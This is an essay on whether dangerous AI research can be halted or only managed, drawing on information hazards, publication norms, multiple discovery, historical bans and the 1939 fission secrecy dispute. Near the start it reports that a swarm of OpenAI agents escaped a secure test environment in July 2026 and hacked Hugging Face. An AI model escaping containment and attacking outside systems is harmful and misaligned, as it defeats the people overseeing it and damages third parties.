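# Can dangerous AI research be stopped, or only managed?

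## What it means to stop research, and what it means to manage it

Dual-use research is research done for good ends whose results could also cause serious harm. A study of how a virus defeats a vaccine is useful to vaccine makers, but also to anyone who wants to get around a vaccine. Physicists faced this problem with nuclear fission in 1939, cryptographers faced it in the 1970s, biologists have faced it several times since, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face it now. Each time, they have disagreed about what anyone can do. Some hold that nobody can halt science, because another group will discover whatever the first declines to. Others hold that researchers can still manage how dangerous capabilities spread by choosing what to publish, when, and to whom. A third group holds that a community can stop a line of research, and sometimes has.

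Without a threshold, the term "dual use" would cover everything. Even a kitchen knife has good and bad uses, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) point out in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, and nobody holds its maker responsible for a stabbing. As the test, they suggest a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence.

In November 2026 the disagreement was taking place within two of the leading AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything the two companies had put on sale. Many employees no longer believed that their employers could release these models safely. Some people in the debate wanted to keep future models inside the companies, some thought the control problems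 could be fixed, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

### Four points at which people can hold back

These employees were arguing about different acts. Someone who fears a technology can try to restrain the research, the publication of its results, the building of a working system from those results, or the deployment of that system. These steps were clearly separate in nuclear physics, where, over more than six years, different people measured fission, published the measurements, built the bomb and dropped it.

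AI research is hard to separate from building the finished system. The developer of a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, finds out what it can do largely by training it, and training is also how the model is built. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Unlike publishing a physics paper, letting anyone download the weights therefore hands over something close to the finished system. A model released this way is called an open-weight model.

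A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it internally, so deployment is not a single act either. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and an attack in July 2026 supports this. According to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a secure test environment that month and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models behind the attack were unreleased, so withholding them from customers did not protect Hugging Face.

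Restraint on publication rests on a different worry, that true information can itself be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for this in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Several of the kinds he listed need quite different remedies. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which an editor can cut. An idea hazard can exist without such details. A well-prepared team may need only the idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb, and a demonstration that something works shows everyone else that the effort is worthwhile. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which published facts matter. A development hazard comes from the growth of a field's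 capabilities, whether or not any enemy is reading, so cutting passages from papers does little to reduce it, and the restraint has to fall on the research or on building the technology.

Attention hazards also make clumsy secrecy dangerous. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recall in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought such weapons were useful and began developing its own. A loud dispute over whether a journal should publish a paper can also signal that the research is useful for causing harm, though on a smaller scale.

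### From full publication to never doing the work

Every field has publication norms, which are shared expectations about what its members publish, in what detail, when and to whom. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) sorts the choices about release by content, timing and distribution. The rough range that follows adds, at the far end, the choices about whether to do the work at all.

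- Full publication: everyone gets the paper, the data, the code and, for AI, the weights, all at once.
- Quiet publication: the authors print the result and refrain from advertising how someone could misuse it.
- Delayed disclosure: the people who can repair a weakness hear of it before the public does.
- Redaction: the authors publish the result without the details that others would need to repeat it.
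- Staged release: a developer releases a model in steps, from less to more capable versions, and watches for misuse.
- Structured access: approved users work with a model or dataset under conditions and never receive a copy.
- Secrecy: the group that did the work keeps it and uses it.
- Moratorium: researchers agree to suspend a kind of work for a set time or until the field meets a condition.
- Relinquishment: nobody does the work.

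The order is only rough, since a company can sell structured access to millions of people while publishing nothing about how it built the model. AI research was also never at the top of the list, despite its reputation for openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few laboratories always published fully runnable systems, and that many left out models, data or code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. AI researchers were already choosing from the list, and they disagreed about whether danger should count among their reasons.

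The last two options require foresight. Lewis and colleagues want scientists to weigh the hazard before the experiment, because by the time a manuscript reaches an editor, several people already have the knowledge. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest a similar review for AI, modeled on the boards that vet research on human subjects, but concede that much AI research aims at very general capabilities, whose uses a reviewer cannot easily predict. A milder form of restraint is for funders to put less money into discovering certain things, which Bostrom counts as a response in its own right. He also thinks that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because the benefits of information far exceed its harms.

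### Three positions that people combine

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, is a prominent proponent of the view that research can't be stopped. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reported that he said in September 2026 that a slowdown in AI will not happen. The usual argument for this view is that abstaining from research changes little if someone else will do it anyway. It appeals to multiple discovery, in which two or more groups independently reach the same result at about the same time.

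People who think research is manageable can accept that a discovery is certain to come, because it may still reach some people years later than others. They focus on diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first have it to others, and try to lengthen the lag between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in a rival's or an open-weight model.

By the autumn of 2026, the view that dangerous AI research can be stopped had a good deal of support inside the AI companies. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that employees were pressing executives for a pause until proper safeguards existed, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But the companies feared that an agreement among themselves might break antitrust law, and Chinese start-ups had competitive models, according to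 the same report. These obstacles to coordination don't show that a coordinated halt would fail, though the second means that agreement among American companies would not be enough.

The view that research cannot be stopped can be combined with the view that it can be managed. Grinbaum and Adomaitis write that research and innovation "are not going to be put to a halt", and then devote their paper to adapting biology's rules for dangerous research to language models. A stranger combination came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on 22 November 2026, when he published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which included internal measurements of how OpenAI's models improve during training. The measurements are of perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts the next fragment of text; lower is better. He accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer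 picture of where OpenAI stood, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

Those measures include a conditional halt. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to common limits and do not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Openness and restraint are not opposites here, because a company discloses more so that the industry can stop. Pachocki points out that a limit based on perplexity alone would miss some gains, since a model that reasons step by step before it answers becomes much more capable without its perplexity falling. He therefore wants other measurements as well.

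Much of the remaining disagreement is about duration. It may be possible to stop a piece of research for two years even if nobody can stop it forever, and whether that delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Managing diffusion requires a way to tell which results to hold back. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer one in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which they wrote during the argument over OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its language model GPT-2. In international relations, the offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to a single item of knowledge, comparing how much it would help attackers with how much it would help defenders.

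Publishing research gives attackers nothing if they would have had the knowledge anyway, a condition that Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves, if they have the expertise and the money, or get it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the chance that another group of scientists will soon publish the same result. They write that researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group reasons that its own paper makes no difference, every group publishes. The rule seems obviously right as a guide to what norm a field should adopt. It is much less help to a laboratory whose rivals have adopted no norm, because withholding its results may achieve nothing.

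Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. Some never read scientific papers, and others would understand a paper but lack the equipment, money or practical knowledge needed to apply it. Together, these two conditions mean that publication matters most to people who can use a result but could not find it themselves, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Research on defence can help attackers too, since knowing how a detector is designed can show them how to avoid it.

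Who benefits from published research depends on what is released. A scientific insight is worth most to strong teams that would not quite have reached it themselves. Code is worth more to weaker teams, because a strong team could write its own from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford the training. A developer who publishes the paper but withholds the weights therefore denies help to people who cannot afford training, while still helping teams that can use the paper.

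Publication helps defenders under the same two conditions: it must give them knowledge or a warning they don't already have, and they must be able to use it. How much it helps them then depends on three other factors.

One factor is how many more people will work on a defence once they know of the problem. Another is whether an effective defence exists at all. A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be fundamental to the system. Shevlane and Dafoe's bleakest example is uranium enrichment, where the blueprint of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The last factor is how hard it is to spread a defence once somebody has found it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The remedy was to abandon master-keyed locks, which meant changing them by hand in buildings all over the world.

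The size of the possible harm then magnifies the result, in whichever direction it points.

### A software flaw and a pathogen

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program. Attackers may well find it too, since new flaws appear constantly and are normally easier to find than scientific discoveries. The software's maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Nearly every factor favours disclosure, provided that the maker is told first, because some flaws take so little skill to exploit that even amateurs can use them once the attack code is public.

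Lewis and colleagues describe a 2001 result in which Australian researchers, looking for a way to control mouse populations, added an immune-system gene, IL-4, to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, and the same change might make smallpox resistant to its vaccine.

Another group at the same institution thought that the result was predictable. If so, attackers might have had the idea anyway, which weakens the case for secrecy and also, as that group argued, the case for doing the experiment. Very few attackers could apply the result, since smallpox no longer circulates and they would have to obtain or make the virus before altering it. Defenders would also struggle to respond, because their existing defence is the vaccine and the finding is that it may fail. Some experts nonetheless thought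 the paper a service, because it showed that vaccination alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. But a drug takes years to develop and cannot be delivered by automatic update, as a software fix can. Lewis and colleagues conclude that disclosure may need a stronger justification where the worst case is a threat to civilisation. They do not say that this paper lacked one, and their framework cannot settle the question, but it does show that the dispute is over how much the paper told attackers and how much work on drugs it prompted.

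Secrecy is not always the safer choice in biology, because it can delay the discovery of mistakes. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence because no antidote existed. This also shut out most of the laboratories that might have developed one. When other laboratories eventually tested the bacterial strains, their findings contradicted the original report on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

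Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is more like a pathogen than a software flaw, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Shortly before they wrote, criminals had used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to run it on everybody's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this analysis preliminary, and it fits the concerns of its time, fake text and fake voices. AI that breaks into computers is a less clear case, because software flaws can be patched. The balance there depends on whether defenders can write and install patches as fast as attackers' models find new flaws.

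### What the framework leaves out

The framework compares only the security benefits of publishing with the security harms. Shevlane and Dafoe say that it should be one input to a decision about publishing, because it omits the other benefits of openness: economic growth, better quality of life, scientific progress, closer scrutiny of what research funding produces, international ties through a global scientific community, and greater civilian control over science. A result could help attackers more than defenders and still deserve publication because of these other benefits.

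Secrecy also benefits some groups. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that less openness could leave control of AI with a few wealthy research groups and nations. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A laboratory that withholds a model for safety also keeps it from competitors, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the motive was safety or competitive advantage.

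### Five questions for any attempt at restraint

Physicists, cryptographers, biologists and AI developers have all tried to hold back some of their work. Their attempts differ so much that we learn little about any of them by calling it a success or a failure, but we can compare them by asking five questions.

1. What did people hold back? It may have been the research, the publication, the building or the deployment, and a restraint on one can leave the other three untouched.
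2. How many others could have done the same thing? This is counterfactual possession for a whole field. A handful of laboratories can settle a matter in one meeting, and several thousand cannot.
3. Who could enforce the restraint? A journal can refuse a paper, a funder can refuse money and a state can prosecute. The signatories of an open letter can do none of these.
4. How long did it hold? A delay of two months is ample for a software patch and nearly useless for a vaccine.
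5. What did people do with the time, and what did it cost them? A pause in which nobody builds a defence only postpones the danger, and the bill includes the cures, the checks on error and the public scrutiny that openness would have brought sooner.

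## The argument that science cannot be stopped

The case against restraint depends mostly on how many other people could do the same work. People who think science cannot be stopped rarely state their full argument, but it needs four premises.

1. A discovery waits on earlier knowledge and tools more than on any individual. Once the pieces exist, someone will put them together.
2. Many groups are able to do so.
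3. Each of them has a motive, such as money, prestige, curiosity or fear of an enemy.
4. Nobody can make the world unlearn a discovery.

Given the last premise, preventing a discovery requires every capable group to hold back permanently, because the discovery has to happen only once. The least cautious of these groups therefore decides for everyone.

Often, though, the idea is the only part the world can't unlearn. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who studies technological risk, gives the example of nuclear weapons. Governments failed to keep the general secrets of the bomb, he writes, but could still restrict the raw materials, processes and key components needed to build one.

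### How much is supposed to be inevitable

People mean different things when they say that science can't be stopped, and evidence against one of these claims often leaves the others standing.

The strongest version of the argument is about the very long run. The technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) states that unless scientific and technological work more or less stops, people will sooner or later gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He argues that even if nobody funds a line of work, better instruments and understanding may eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough, or somebody may reach the same capability indirectly.

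Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort ever produces it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research goes on elsewhere. Sandberg adds that the conjecture can't be true of every possible machine, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts and the resources within our reach are finite. But he finds this objection uninteresting and cares more about whether an advanced civilisation could get any significant capability it wanted.

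The conjecture includes no time limit. Sandberg illustrates it with two examples. Leonardo da Vinci imagined a flying machine driven by an airscrew, and helicopters followed a few centuries later. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers finished most of one in 1991, although the workshops of Babbage's own day could probably have made the parts. If a delay of 170 years counts as support for the conjecture, it is almost impossible to refute, since anyone can say that an unbuilt technology will come later. It also doesn't help much in judging whether people could delay a technology by ten years.

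The conjecture also doesn't settle what happens once a capability exists. Bostrom points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines could not have come before long sea voyages. That order would have spared the New World its massive epidemics, even though the final list of inventions would be the same.

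A second version of the argument is political and holds that no coalition for restraint will last. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, sets out the reasoning in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). A company or state that holds back alone gives up a large advantage, perhaps to a less scrupulous developer. If several hold back together, they have to negotiate, monitor and enforce a ban on a technology that changes quickly and has many peaceful uses. This claim is easier to test than Bostrom's conjecture because it concerns particular parties at a particular time, and it may be true of only some technologies.

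Some who make the political claim also profit from it. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) regards the claim as the latest form of technological determinism, the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them, and notes that AI companies have an obvious interest in the public believing it. The companies may still be right, but believing the prediction can help make it come true, since a developer who expects every rival to continue has less reason to stop.

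A narrower version of the argument concerns one scientist's personal responsibility. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, has consoled himself with the thought that if he had not done it, "somebody else would have". This could be true even if a coalition would have succeeded in stopping the research, and it leaves out how much later somebody else would have done it.

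### What multiple discovery shows

The main evidence for the first two premises is that people keep making the same discovery independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) based their argument in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* largely on a list of 148 such cases. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010). Ogburn and Thomas thought that once an invention's preconditions were in place, someone would inevitably make it.

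The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need special explanation. A discovery may look solitary only because its announcement made everyone else stop working on it. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* makes much the same claim about technology. It reports that, according to surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, two or more independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time, and the exceptions often came from an accident or experimental error.

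However, Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists prove only that independent discovery is possible, because nobody drew them from a complete set of ideas. Researchers who start from something closer to a complete set find far fewer cases. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966 and found that 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. Clancy estimates that the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%, assuming the average project was half finished. Hill and Stein used a database in which structural biologists deposit their models of proteins before publication, and found independent discoverers for 2.9% of the proteins. The rate is lower still for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first,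 which Clancy compares with 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of about 0.02%.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped a project. If the chance of somebody else publishing the result stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. By this estimate, most ordinary papers would probably have gone unwritten for two decades if their authors had given up.

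The worry is about important results, though, and important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins, and the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If a rival has a 10% chance each year of publishing an important result, the chance that the result stays undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12%.

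*How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, a survey of about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970, supports the same conclusion. It lists 105 inventions for which more than one person had made a serious attempt or described a workable mechanism, and 72 that had more than one success or near-success. Seven men in four countries, unknown to one another, discovered stainless steel. Deciding which efforts were independent took some judgement. Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, for example, was not clearly independent, because he apparently began work on it after reverse-engineering a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

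But these counts include only discoveries that somebody made. They leave out any that several groups could have made but none did, so even a very long list of multiples can't show that every possible discovery gets made.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned funders who regarded duplicate research as waste that if they funded only one or a few grants for a problem, its solution might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He meant this as a criticism of the policy, but the same policy would suit someone who wanted to delay a discovery.

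It therefore matters whether people can foresee a dangerous result. Clancy thinks science is most fragile where an idea's importance is clear only in hindsight, because few people are looking for it. The altered mousepox virus could be an example, since the Australian group was trying to control mice, although colleagues at the same institution thought the result was predictable. At the other extreme, every developer knows that a more capable AI model would be worth having, so several groups will usually be trying to build one.

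### How long a discovery waits when groups drop out

A simple model shows how the number of groups working on a problem affects the wait for a discovery. Suppose that each of ten groups makes the discovery at a rate of 0.05 a year, regardless of what the others do or how long it has already been trying. The rates add up to 0.5 a year for the whole field, so the expected wait is 1/0.5, or 2 years.

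| Groups still working | Combined rate per year | Expected wait | Chance of discovery within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 2 years | 92% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 2.2 years | 89% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 years | 71% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 years | 22% |

If one of the ten groups leaves, the expected wait grows by less than three months. If nine leave, it becomes ten times as long, but the last group still has a better than one-in-five chance of succeeding within five years.

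Groups are rarely equal. If one accounts for half of the field's total rate, its exit alone doubles the wait from 2 years to 4. Merton similarly argued that others would eventually have made a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to do so.

The model can also be applied to Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done it. Each of ten equal groups has a one-in-ten chance of being first. If the group that would have been first had never started, one of the other nine would have done it, but 2.2 years later on average. A group deciding whether to leave doesn't know whether it would be first, so it must multiply those 2.2 years by one in ten, which gives the extra 0.2 years in the table.

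Multiples, where groups independently make the same discovery, can be fairly rare even in a crowded field like this one. Suppose the first group to succeed takes six months to publish and the other nine carry on unaware. The chance that at least one of them also succeeds in that time is only about 20%. Most discoveries would look like the work of a single group even though nine others were capable of making them, so a shortage of multiples doesn't prove that one group's restraint would have made a lasting difference.

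Real fields differ from the model in ways that mostly support the pessimists. When a group quits, its staff may join its rivals, and the field's total rate then hardly falls. The rivals may hurry because the prize is still there, though they may also relax because they have less competition. Rates also tend to rise as tools get better and cheaper. If the last remaining group's rate doubled every two years, the median wait would be about 5 years instead of about 14.

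Shevlane and Dafoe answer "it will be published anyway" by saying that researchers should choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. Their answer makes sense given this arithmetic. A group that considers only its own exit expects to gain less than three months of delay, so it stays in. If five groups reason this way, they lose the two years of delay they could have gained by leaving together. But a group that follows the rule alone still gains less than three months.

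### Relinquishment and its critics

The computer scientist Bill Joy reached the opposite conclusion from the fatalists in his 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He thought nobody could build a shield against some future technologies, and wrote, in a passage Maas quotes, that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". By this he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous.

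Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, replied that giving up whole fields would take a totalitarian government to enforce, and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted giving up only narrow and especially dangerous applications. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) calls giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising", because inventive activity would have to almost stop everywhere in the world. He thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

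Joy, however, wanted to limit only the technologies that were too dangerous. The objection to a general halt applies to his proposal only if people can't separate those technologies from the rest. Uranium enrichment is fairly easy to separate, but general-purpose AI is harder because the same model may write software, help a chemist and find flaws in a bank's computers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think people underestimate their power to obstruct a technology. *Can a technology really be stopped?* lists things the United States already regulates strictly, including new drugs, nuclear power, housing, agriculture, childcare and hair styling, which requires a licensing exam in every state. Yudkowsky and Soares consider much of this regulation excessive, and say that American rules essentially destroyed the nuclear power industry.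 They think the obstacle to stopping superintelligence is that people don't understand the threat.

Their examples show that governments can slow things down, but these are mostly domestic rules that work without any rival state's cooperation. The United States can license hairdressers regardless of what China does. The rules also mainly restrict what people can sell and use. A slow drug regulator delays a medicine and raises its price, but laboratories at home and abroad keep looking for new ones.

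Still, slowing a technology is easier than stopping it. Few people doubt that money, cheap materials and favorable laws speed a technology up, so removing them would probably slow it down. It is harder to know whether governments would do this to AI. Experts disagree about the size of the danger, the economic cost would be large, and several countries would have to act at about the same time. Heavy regulation could also slow research on AI safety as much as research on AI itself, in which case the extra time would be of little use.

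### Technologies that people gave up

If dangerous technologies were unstoppable, there should be few that people could have developed but didn't. Maas found dozens of possible cases, but whether each is an example of restraint depends on why development stalled.

Some of the delays involved no restraint. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. These cases don't show that a society can choose to stop something dangerous, but they do weaken the first premise, because the necessary components were available for a very long time and nobody combined them.

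Other projects ended for reasons that had little to do with danger. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early version of an internet, and conflicts of interest among the French elite ended the hovertrain. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Several of the world's richest companies now pursue that programme's goal, so ending it delayed the research at most.

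Several apparent successes look more like technologies that didn't work or that few people wanted. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. But Sandberg describes the cloud seeding in that war as limited and unreliable, and says nobody has yet made weather modification militarily useful. He also thinks bans on human reproductive cloning have held simply because demand is very low. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, and it is hard to say whether this was because of restraint or because nobody could think of a use for it.

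Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for restraint. By Maas's count, states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and they abandoned most of them. Some of these states may have found the cost too high, but they can't have thought the bomb impossible, because it plainly works. Blinding lasers are a smaller example. A 1995 United Nations protocol banned them before any army had used them in battle, when the International Committee of the Red Cross believed that their production was imminent. The restraint was partial, since armies have developed other weapons that dazzle people.

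These cases are evidence against the political version of the argument, since many states that could have sought a powerful weapon chose not to. They don't weaken the strong version, because physicists had already made the discovery, other states kept their bombs, and the abstaining states only gave up building their own.

The very long bans sometimes cited in these discussions need more care. Maas mentions a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan. Sandberg looked at two similar popular examples, China's ban on overseas trade and the Ottoman ban on printing, and found both highly debatable. The Ottoman ban may be largely a story Europeans told to explain the empire's supposed backwardness.

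Maas argues that his list is probably too short, because historians remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but record little or nothing about technologies that nobody built. When a state gives up a powerful technology because of its risks, people also tend to assume later that it could never have worked, since otherwise the state would have raced to build it. This is a fair warning against dismissing every case as unviable. But the historical record can also miss failures of restraint, because secret programmes that continue under a ban are hard to count too.

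Maas himself doesn't think the record makes restraint on AI likely. He names three conditions that seem to have helped states or companies hold back on their own: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in firm control of the technology, and public aversion. He judges all three to be absent or weaker in AI. The first may be the hardest to create, because an AI company can sell each model while it trains the next, whereas a developer of nuclear-powered aircraft had nothing to sell until the aircraft flew.

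Sandberg's review of past bans found mixed results. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but once the weights are public, anyone can copy them as easily as any other file. AI also has many developers with very strong incentives, so it belongs mostly among the technologies that are hard to ban.

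### What happened when scientists lost money or contact

Case histories can't show what would have happened without the restraint. Wars, secrecy orders and funding rules offer better tests because they cut off some researchers, so historians and economists can compare the work before and after.

The First World War divided international science into two camps. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and that conferences with speakers from both sides largely ceased until well after the war. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. To see whether the two camps still worked on the same things, they translated the titles of papers into English and measured how closely each title resembled the five most similar titles from each camp. Before 1914, papers resembled the other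 camp's work about as closely as work from their own country. The difference then grew every year until the war ended. It stopped growing when the journals began to circulate again, but it didn't disappear.

If discoveries depended only on a common stock of knowledge, the two camps' research should have stayed roughly parallel. It didn't, which counts against the first premise. But the war also gave governments on each side urgent problems for scientists to solve, which could have made their research diverge even if every journal had arrived on time. Also, two papers with similar titles may share a topic without reporting the same discovery.

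The Cold War separated scientists for longer. Borjas and Doran, also in Clancy's account, describe areas of mathematics that flourished in Moscow but that Americans hardly touched. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet the total output of mathematics and the citations to it changed little after the two sides resumed contact. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently.

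Patent secrecy is closer to deliberate restraint, because officials choose which inventions they consider dangerous. The United States has ordered inventors to keep some patents secret since at least the 1930s, and Congress formalised the practice in 1952. Sandberg, citing research by Gross, reports that the orders appear to have kept inventions out of the public domain. They also reduced further invention and commercial use, even after the government lifted them. Reducing further invention is desirable if the original invention was a weapon, but not if it was a useful material.

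Secrecy does not stop rivals from finding the same thing independently, and it can leave them duplicating work they would otherwise have dropped. Lück and colleagues studied a change at the American patent office, which began to disclose applications after 18 months rather than when it granted the patent. According to Clancy, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. Before the change, some inventors had evidently been reinventing things they didn't know about. A laboratory that withholds a result may therefore delay groups that could only have copied it, but have much less effect on those already working towards it.

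Withdrawing public money did less to restrain stem-cell research. A 1996 law barred American federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. In 2001 the government allowed funding for work on 61 existing embryonic stem-cell lines, but the federal role remained small. Private funders continued to support the research, and several states then funded it themselves to keep it from moving abroad. The field continues in the United States and elsewhere. In the model's terms, the government had removed one large source of funds, but other groups could still do the work and other funders could replace the money.

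Even so, Sandberg concludes that bans affect research and commercial development more than the technologies themselves. One more prohibition changes little for a drug smuggler, who is already breaking the law. But most researchers work openly, in organisations that try to obey the law, and they want funding and the respect of their peers, which a government or a profession can take away.

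## Physicists withhold papers on nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing a great deal of energy. They did not yet know whether this splitting, called fission, also releases neutrons, which could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Some neutrons always escape, and other atoms absorb some, so each fission has to release clearly more than one for the reaction to keep going. If every fission led to two more, 80 rounds of doubling would split half a kilogram of uranium. The average number of neutrons per fission, which is about 2.5, therefore largely determined whether uranium could drive a power station or a bomb.

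The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

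### Szilard's campaign in 1939

Szilard was living in New York without a job when he heard about fission. He wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's reason was that he saw only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that a 10 per cent chance was not remote if it could kill them. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while Szilard wanted to prepare for it.

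On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that he might soon send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

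The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then had to decide whether to let the journal print them. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, opposed publication. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision, until he heard about the French paper and concluded there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was what mattered. He also expected Joliot to stop publishing too if Columbia withheld its papers, because if he continued, the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs.

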